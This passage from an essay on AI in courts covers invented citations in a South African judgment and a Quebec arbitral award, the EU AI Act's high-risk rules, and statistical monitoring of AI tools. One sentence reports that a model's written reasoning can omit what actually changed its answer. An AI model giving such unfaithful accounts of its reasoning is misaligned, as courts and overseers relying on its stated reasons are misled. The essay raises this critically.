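When a language model may have written part of a judgment, the losing party can object that the judge did not decide the case. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) shows how difficult this is to prove. Three judges heard an urgent appeal from an acting judge's decision in a dispute over two children's schooling. Shortly before the hearing, one side's lawyers submitted a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment, and the court's own list has 12.

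Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by a South African law firm, describes the errors. Some real cases had the wrong citations. Some quotations combined passages from other cases that the judgment did not cite. The acting judge cited one nonexistent case five times. A senior librarian and a court researcher confirmed the errors.

Judge Opperman, who agreed with the result in a separate opinion, thought AI was "the most plausible explanation" for the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If the evidence had shown that a machine was the true decision-maker, Opperman would have held that this violated the constitutional right to a hearing before a court. That statement was not necessary to the result, so it does not bind other courts. Opperman referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, a professional regulator, and the acting judge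 has not yet had a chance to respond.

Better investigation by the lawyers might not have helped. South African law presumes that judges keep their oath of office, and a party needs strong evidence to rebut this. The best evidence would be drafts, notes and chatbot logs, but judges' deliberations are confidential. According to press reports cited by Webber Wentzel, a draft policy would require South African judges to disclose any material use of generative AI in a judgment. An appeal court could then start from the judge's own account of how they used it.

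An appeal court can correct a ruling that relies on an invented precedent without knowing who invented it. But the source of the error matters when a party argues that no judge considered their case, because correcting the law does not give that party the hearing they missed.

### The arbitrator's award in Quebec

A court in Quebec went further than Opperman. Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator in Montreal, had ruled against a care home and an association of such homes in a dispute with a public health authority. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the analysis in his award cited five sources that did not exist: three court cases, an academic article and another award. It also cited a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point it was cited for.

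Courts generally cannot overturn an arbitrator's award for errors of law. The losing side therefore argued that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had breached the agreed procedure by handing over part of his decision to AI. Judge Martin Sheehan accepted this argument in April 2026. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026). *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes the finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (Sookman, 2026) traces the ruling to the principle that "he who decides must hear".

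Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the award was set aside because relying on invented authorities undermined the integrity of the process, not because of the use of AI in itself. The parties' agreement also matters. The parties in Quebec had agreed to have Jeanniot decide, whereas people who opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator have agreed to let a model draft their award.

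False citations are still weak evidence about who decided the case. An arbitrator might reach his own conclusion and then ask a chatbot for authorities to support it, much as the judges in Shenzhen did. He would have decided the case himself, although his written reasons would be unreliable. Another arbitrator might adopt a chatbot's conclusion without thinking, and if all the citations were real, nobody would suspect it. As language models invent fewer citations, courts will lose the clue that exposed the South African judgment and the Quebec award.

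### When the score is the decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

EU data-protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. On that interpretation, the borrower would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender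 did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or explicitly consented to by the person. The person may then be entitled to have a human intervene, to contest the result, and to receive the explanation that the court later described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

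A criminal judge's use of a risk score comes under EU rules separate from those applied in *SCHUFA*, but the reasoning in that case is still useful to any court that suspects a human check is only a formality. The court can ask how often officials depart from the tool's output. If they refuse 99 of the 100 people whom the tool marks as unsuitable, the tool may in effect be making the decision. But a high rate of agreement is not proof, because officials might have decided the same way without the tool, as the judge in Dane County mostly did. The court therefore needs a comparison with decisions made without the tool. If no comparison is available, it can ask to see cases in which officials disagreed with the tool and examine whether their managers allowed it.

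Virginia's sentencing scores would probably not count as decisions under this test, since judges often departed from the recommendations. A filing tool's output might count if clerks never check it, even though the builder calls the tool administrative support.

### How much explanation to demand

Even when a person clearly made the decision, a court must decide how much explanation of the tool to require. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors argue that critics hold machines to a standard that human judges do not meet. A judge explains a sentence by stating her aims and beliefs, such as that prison is necessary because the defendant is likely to reoffend, and nobody asks how her neurons produced that belief. Zerilli and his co-authors would generally accept the same kind of explanation from a machine.

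In the 1975 bail study, judges misdescribed how they reached their decisions. If a court rejects a tool because the tool's explanation may not describe the real cause of its output, the court should remember that a judge's explanation may have the same flaw.

But this standard is too easy for a language model to meet, because the model can write convincing reasons for almost any result. Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that a model's written reasoning can also omit what changed its answer. A risk score, by contrast, has no aims or beliefs that could serve as reasons, so someone has to explain its arithmetic in words, and that explanation may be wrong.

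There are also good reasons to demand more of a machine than of a judge. One judge's bad habit affects only the cases she hears, whereas OxRec's faults affected scores throughout the Dutch probation service. Some checks are also possible only with machines. For example, a court can change one fact and run a tool again, but a judge given the same case twice would remember the first hearing. It would be odd to give up this test because it cannot be used on judges. The double-standard argument is stronger against people who want to ban a well-tested tool until someone can explain every number in it.

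In *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing American administrative law can accommodate machine learning. An agency would have to explain what it designed the algorithm to achieve and show that it works, but would not have to reveal every detail or trace how the inputs produced each result.

For due process challenges, courts rely on the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about Social Security disability benefits. A court weighs how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an additional safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims and a tool wrongly refuses 5%. Although the tool makes fewer mistakes, the court must still consider whether another safeguard is worth adding.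 If letting claimants check their inputs costs $20 per claim and lowers the error rate to 3%, the agency spends $1,000 for each wrongful refusal it prevents. That is cheap if the refusal would deprive someone of years of benefits.

The approach suits a risk score with sound local validation better than a draft judgment, which nobody can validate in the same way. It can also make courts too trusting. The Dutch probation service could have described OxRec's purpose and cited published validation studies while its software was using the wrong formula. A reviewing court therefore needs proof that the installed version works, and the claimant needs a way to show that it failed in her case.

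Some scholars, including Frank Pasquale in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), regard human judgment as part of the legal process itself. On this view, due process includes a decision by a person who can explain it and answer for it. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), that in a democracy those who judge should be people who could themselves be judged. Neither a more accurate model nor a faithful explanation of its calculation would meet either demand, because both require a person to decide.

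This is the best account of what the losing parties in Quebec missed. It is less convincing for decisions that require no judgment, such as whether a form arrived before a fixed deadline, as long as a person can correct mistakes. An official can also easily meet the demand on paper by signing reasons that a model wrote. Applying Pasquale's view therefore requires evidence that the official examined the case. Time spent on the file, changes to the draft and answers to the party's main arguments are useful evidence, though none is conclusive.

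Deeks would let judges develop the standard case by case, which would help fit the explanation to the dispute. Pickett needed source code, while someone whose file lists a conviction by mistake needs only a second run of the tool. But judges can build a standard only from the cases that reach them. The Houston teachers settled before trial, and a person who does not know that an official used a tool will never bring a case. An appeal may also take so long that the agency has replaced the model by the time the court rules. A list of minimum requirements, such as the one in the draft note to Rule 707, would give judges a starting point without fixing the standard for every tool.

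These positions support different demands for different tools. For a points table, the court can require the whole calculation. For a complex risk model, it should require validation results, the person's inputs and permission to test the model on altered versions of the case. It should not accept a language model's written reasons as proof of how the model reached its answer. An official who uses the model's draft therefore has to give reasons that are supported by the case file and the law.

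### Questions for a reviewing court

| Question | What can answer it | Remedy if there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person know about the tool and its inputs? | The case log and the report the official saw | Disclosure, and a chance to respond before a new decision |
| Were the inputs correct? | A second run with the corrected facts | A new decision if the result changes or the official relied on the false fact |
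| Did the software follow its formula? | A hand calculation for the version in use | A new decision, and a rerun of other cases scored by that version |
| Is the tool accurate for people like this one? | Local validation results for the relevant group | A new decision without the score, or a declaration that the agency must do the research |
| Do the cited cases and evidence exist, and do they support the reasons? | A check of each citation against its source | Annulment, unless the sound reasons are enough by themselves |
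| Did a person decide? | Any disclosure of AI use, and how often officials depart from the tool | A new hearing before someone else |
| Can the authority explain how it used the output? | The written reasons and the tool's documentation | Better reasons or, as Sales proposes, a presumption that the decision was unlawful |

Courts often refuse a remedy if the error made no difference to the decision, and with risk scores this rule can deny a remedy to people for whom the error did make a difference. In Dane County, 58% of people with a new-crime score of 5 got a signature bond when the judge had no printout, compared with 45% when the judge had one. So of every 100 such people whose scores the judge saw, 55 did not get a signature bond, and about 13 of those 55 would have got one without the printout. Suppose a software fault had produced all those scores. Each of the 55 could show only a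 24% chance that the score had changed the decision. If the court required them to prove that it probably had, all 55 would lose, including the 13 or so who would have got a signature bond without the score.

In England and Wales, a court reviewing an official's decision must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a probability of 76% counts as "highly likely". When a score is faulty, a better approach would be for the court to order a new decision if the score could realistically have mattered, unless the official's reasons show that it did not.

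The person who makes the new decision should not know the old score. An official who has read "high risk" may still be influenced by it after a court has ruled it out, so the case should go to a colleague whose file omits the score. If the fault affects other people, the court should also consider ordering the agency to find and notify them, as far as the court's powers allow. Otherwise only those who can afford a lawyer will benefit. If the person being assessed is in jail, the new hearing has to take place within days, because a remedy after the trial cannot restore the time spent there.

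## Supervising a tool while it is in use

Courts review few of the decisions made with a tool, so someone also has to keep checking the tool as long as officials use it. The EU's AI Act will require much of this checking for high-risk AI systems. Elsewhere, it depends mostly on government policy or the courts' own rules.

### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

The Act's annex of high-risk uses covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Under Recital 61, this includes arbitration and similar procedures if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, so a European version of the AAA's AI arbitrator would be high-risk. The annex also covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend. Since February 2025 the Act has banned such tools if they predict crime solely from a person's profile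 or personality.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The European Commission gives these examples for courts:

| Task | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writing a draft judgment, even in a small claim | Improving the style of a judge's own draft |
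| Research | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Searching a database by keyword |
| Sorting | Recommending whether a case is admissible | Sorting new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance |
| Hearings | Possibly, selecting the key arguments from a transcript | Transcribing the recording |

Some tools in the last column, such as transcription software, fall outside the annex. Others fall within it but qualify for an exemption because they do a narrow procedural task, prepare for a person's assessment, or improve work that a person has finished. A tool that profiles people never qualifies for an exemption. A builder who relies on an exemption must document the reasons before selling the tool and register it in an EU database.

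The Commission assesses a tool's functions together. Software that only groups similar claims could be exempt, but if it also suggests wording for the decision, the whole tool is high-risk. Builders therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk tools by describing each function separately.

The categories depend on how close a tool is to the decision, which is a poor guide to how much harm its errors can do. If transcription software drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, the judge may decide the case on the opposite of what the witness said. The Commission acknowledges that such errors may affect fundamental rights but still leaves the software out. It also leaves out tools that build a chronology from the evidence, although a missing event in a chronology is as hard to notice as a missing fact in a summary. Software that assigns cases to judges by workload is also excluded, despite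 Poland's experience. A court should check these tools even where the Act does not require it.

### The duties and their dates

The builder of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life by listing foreseeable harms, reducing them, and revising the list as results from live use come in. The system must keep logs automatically and let the person overseeing it understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.

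The court or agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system. If the system appears to endanger people's rights, the court or agency must suspend it and inform the builder and the regulator. Public bodies must also assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

The builder and the user must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a score that predicts reoffending within two years, because the logs would be gone before anyone could compare the predictions with what happened.

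The builder also needs a plan for monitoring the system after its release. The EU had intended to impose a standard template for these plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dropped the mandatory template and instead calls for guidance and a voluntary template from the Commission by 2 September 2027. Builders can then fit the plan to the tool, but the Act does not specify how many cases they should check, so a court should set that number in the contract.

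The same regulation postponed the main duties for stand-alone systems, including court tools and risk scores, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its builder significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. The exemption also covers new copies of the same design, so a builder who supplies one court in November 2027 could keep supplying the same tool to other courts for more than two years without meeting the new requirements.

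This rewards builders and agencies for not updating old tools. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate's report on OxRec, recommends retraining the tool periodically. If the probation service retrained it in 2028, the change might count as significant and bring the duties forward by two years. The service would then have a reason to keep the old Swedish weights until 2030.

### Is a fixed formula AI?

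These duties apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system. The probation service argued that it is not, because it does not keep learning while in use. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* rejects this argument because, under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after its release but doesn't have to. An AI system must, however, infer from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction. According to the Inspectorate, OxRec does this because a computer derived its weights from the records of prisoners whose later offences were known, which is a form of machine learning. The Inspectorate therefore considers OxRec a high-risk AI system. The Act does not ban it, because a member of staff makes the final assessment and does not rely on profiling alone.

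Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), agree that a tool need not keep learning, but they think the Inspectorate is too certain about the rest. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Researchers decide which inputs to include and how to combine them, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can identify young defendants with many convictions as a separate group without researchers specifying it. If inference requires something like that, OxRec falls outside the Act.

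But computer scientists routinely describe some equally simple methods as machine learning, including one common in spam filters. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that whether people call a method statistics or machine learning depends partly on their discipline and purpose. Statisticians traditionally want to explain a relationship, while machine-learning researchers want to predict new cases, which is what OxRec does.

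They leave the choice between the two interpretations open because both have serious drawbacks. A broad interpretation could extend the Act to ordinary statistical formulas in schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow one would exclude scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act expressly lists the assessment of reoffending risk as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines favour the broad interpretation but are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

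The Inspectorate has the better argument on OxRec, since prediction from past records is the kind of output the Act describes. It is harder to defend the Inspectorate's view that STATIC-99R, the tool for sex offenders, is not AI because people devised its scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that those rules also came from statistical research, and that the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for things like sorting a customer database. It would be odd if a builder could avoid the Act by rounding a model's weights to whole points.

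Canada's federal government avoids this dispute through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in making an administrative decision, and it expressly includes regression and rule-based systems. Both Dutch tools would fit that description.

Before using a system, a Canadian agency completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The agency must publish the assessment, monitor the system's results, and keep the right to test privately built software.

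The agency scores its own system, which is the weak point. A score above 50% of the maximum puts a system at level three, but an agency that reports enough safeguards can deduct 15%. A system at 55% would then drop to level two, where it can make decisions without human involvement. Outside readers can check the published answers only if those answers are detailed enough to dispute.

### What a public register adds

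The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, but OxRec was not in it when the Inspectorate investigated. The probation service planned to add its tools by the end of 2025. The AI Act's database will cover the whole EU, and public authorities will have to record in it which high-risk systems they use. A judge's drafting tool would appear in the public part, but systems for law enforcement go into a restricted part that only authorities can read, so defence lawyers may be unable to look up a tool like OxRec.

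People can learn from a register entry that a tool exists and whom to ask about it, but the tool still needs to be inspected. OxRec's formula was public throughout the years when the software applied it to the wrong people. A more useful register would also give the version in use, the date and result of the last validation, and any known faults.

### Why an outside regulator cannot simply inspect a court

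A regulator that could ask a judge why she rejected a tool's draft, or order her to use a particular score, could influence her decisions. She might follow the tool to avoid being questioned. The government appoints or pays many regulators, and it is also a party to many cases. Even a request for logs could reveal what a judge was considering before she decided.

The AI Act assigns supervision of AI tools for the administration of justice to data-protection authorities or to bodies with similar guarantees of independence (myctrl.tools, *Article 74.8*). This supervision may not affect the independence of judges or interfere with their judicial work. The EU's AI Office supervises some tools whose builder also makes the underlying language model, but the European Parliament and Council excluded justice tools from this power.

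A regulator can still test the software, examine the builder's files and take a faulty product off the market, since none of this requires it to assess any judgment. The judiciary should check how judges use the tool, and could give the regulator totals, such as the number of faulty summaries, without identifying judges or cases.

England and Wales leave more to the judges. In the Ministry of Justice's *Courts* (2025), a written parliamentary answer, a minister said that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies. The judges set these out more fully in October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AI may support judicial decisions but, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reports, may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A steering group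 under the lead judge for AI examines each new product or use before it can go ahead, and staff can take concerns to the group. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web.

Pilots have tested AI tools for summaries, transcription, chronologies and other tasks. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the requirement that a judge has "reviewed, verified and approved" every output used in judicial work. This is practical for a citation, but to verify that a summary omits nothing important, a judge has to read the whole document, and the summary then saves little time. The pilots also examined how much human checking the tools need, and publishing those results would let outsiders assess whether the rule is realistic.

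Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use AI to make its judgments without first consulting the public. Letting courts set their own rules in this way protects judges' independence from ministers, but it also means that judges supervise themselves. An outside statistician who reports publicly on error rates but has no say in any case could reduce that problem without threatening judges' independence.

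### How many cases to check

Suppose a tribunal uses a language model to summarise case files, and long experience has shown serious errors in 10% of the summaries. The builder updates the model, and the tribunal wants to know whether the rate has risen to 13%. Reviewers compare a random sample of new summaries with the files. With $p_0$ as the old error rate and $p_1$ as the new one, the number they need is

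$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm, in either direction, at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The calculation gives about 840 summaries. At the old rate, reviewers would expect 84 errors among them, but chance alone could easily produce up to about 101. At the new rate, they would expect 109 and would find more than 101 about four times in five.

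A tribunal that can check 300 summaries a year would have to wait a long time:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Summaries to check | Time at 300 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | About 4 months |
| 15% | 320 | About 13 months |
| 13% | 840 | Almost 3 years |
| 11% | 7,200 | 24 years |

These figures apply only if the tribunal knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate too, it needs about 1,770 summaries from before the update and the same number from after it.

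Checking more often does not solve the problem. If the tribunal tests a separate batch every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can lower that chance by setting a stricter limit for each month, but each batch then has to be larger.

A small tribunal can't rely on random samples to find modest changes in a tool's performance. It can pool its results with other tribunals that use the same version of the tool in the same way. It can also keep a fixed set of test files with known answers and run them after every update. For a risk score, a single unexplained difference justifies an investigation, because the same inputs should always give the same score. For a language model, the tribunal has to run each file several times and compare the results.

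Sampling by group also helps. Suppose 5% of claimants gave evidence through an interpreter, and an update raises the error rate for their summaries from 10% to 40%. The overall rate rises only to 11.5%, and a random sample would need more than 3,200 summaries to detect the increase reliably. But if reviewers check just 20 summaries from the interpreter group, they have a 95% chance of finding five or more errors. At the old rate, the chance would be about 4%.

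### When the outcome takes two years

Checking predictions of reoffending takes the time needed to collect enough cases plus the wait for their outcomes. Suppose a probation office scores 70 people a month and its tool develops a fault in January 2028. The office needs a year to score 840 people, and the last of them finish their two-year follow-up around the beginning of 2031. By then the office will have scored about 2,500 people with the faulty tool.

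A larger service has enough cases but must wait just as long. Dutch probation staff, for example, scored roughly 840 people a week with OxRec. One week's scores would have been enough to detect a change of this size, but only after two years, and staff would have produced another 87,000 scores by then.

The service therefore has to watch for earlier signs. Each week it can track the share of people labelled "high", the mix of ages and offences, the number of blank fields, and how often staff disagree with the score. A sudden change in any of these does not show that the scores are wrong, since the police may be arresting different people. The service can also count new offences within six months, but a tool may predict early offences well and later ones badly.

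None of these signs would have revealed a fault that was there from the first day, as OxRec's were, because nothing changed.

### When to pause

Before an agency starts using a tool, it should decide what would make it pause that tool, because later it will depend on it. The Inspectorate thought it logical to repair OxRec as quickly as possible and to pause it if it could not be repaired soon. But the Inspectorate had not studied how a pause would affect the probation service's work, and the service expected very harmful effects. An agency that practises working without its tool for one week a year would know how serious the effects of a pause would be.

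The right threshold for pausing a tool depends on what happens without it. If an agency pauses a summary tool, staff read the files themselves and the agency loses time, so a strong suspicion of a fault is enough reason to pause. If it pauses a risk score, staff fall back on their own predictions, which may be worse. Suppose the score misclassifies 25% of people after a fault and staff alone misclassify 30%. Pausing the score for everyone would then increase errors, but if the fault is concentrated in one group, the agency can stop using the score for that group.

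Some problems justify pausing the tool immediately, without statistical evidence. They include a proven calculation error that changes people's labels and that nobody can correct within days, and an update that the builder installed without telling the agency. A logging failure also justifies a pause because the agency would be unable to trace the people affected. Someone other than the person who ordered the pause should approve the restart after seeing the test results.

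### Finding and reopening the affected cases

The agency first establishes when the fault began and which versions contained it. For a risk score, it then applies the corrected formula to the saved inputs of every affected case. Suppose this changes the label in 900 of 10,000 cases, and the original label was too high in 600 of them and too low in 300. If 80 of the 600 people are still in custody, their cases come first. People under supervision or awaiting a decision come next, followed by those whose sentence has ended but whose file still contains the wrong score.

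A language model is harder to supervise because it may summarise the same file differently the second time, and the builder may have withdrawn the old version. The agency therefore needs to keep the summary the official read, the prompt and the version number. Reviewers must then compare the summary with the file. If there are too many summaries to read, they can begin with refusals and the kinds of case that had the most errors in the sample.

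Everyone whose label changed should get a letter that gives the old and correct results and explains how to ask for a new decision. An agency can often reopen its own decisions, but changing a court's final judgment usually requires an appeal or a special procedure, and the time limit may have passed before anyone discovered the fault. Legislators could start the time limit on the day the person receives the letter.

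If a score was too low, reopening a finished case to make the sentence harsher would punish the defendant for the state's mistake, and many legal systems forbid it. The agency can still use the correct score in later decisions, such as how closely to supervise the defendant.

### Who should pay

Checking a tool's output can take more time than the tool saves. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, a summary saved caseworkers 23 of the roughly 72 minutes they otherwise spent on a transcript. If checking a summary means reading the transcript in full, 840 checks take about 1,000 hours. The tool has to summarise more than 2,600 interviews to save that much time. A tribunal with 300 cases a year would take almost nine years to reach that number, so it should share the checks with others or do without the tool.

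EU law partly settles who pays for supervision. When the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it can recover the full cost of its investigation from that company. The Office does not supervise court tools, but member states can give their own regulators a similar power. That power would not cover the cost of monitoring that finds nothing wrong, which will be most of it.

The builder should pay to test each new version, repair its own faults and rerun past cases, because it can prevent those faults most cheaply. The court or agency should pay for the regular checks of live cases and choose the reviewers itself, since reviewers who depend on the builder for work have a reason to find few errors. The court or agency can recover part of this cost by negotiating a lower price for the tool. People whose cases were affected by a fault should pay nothing, either to have their cases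 rerun or for a lawyer to explain the new result.
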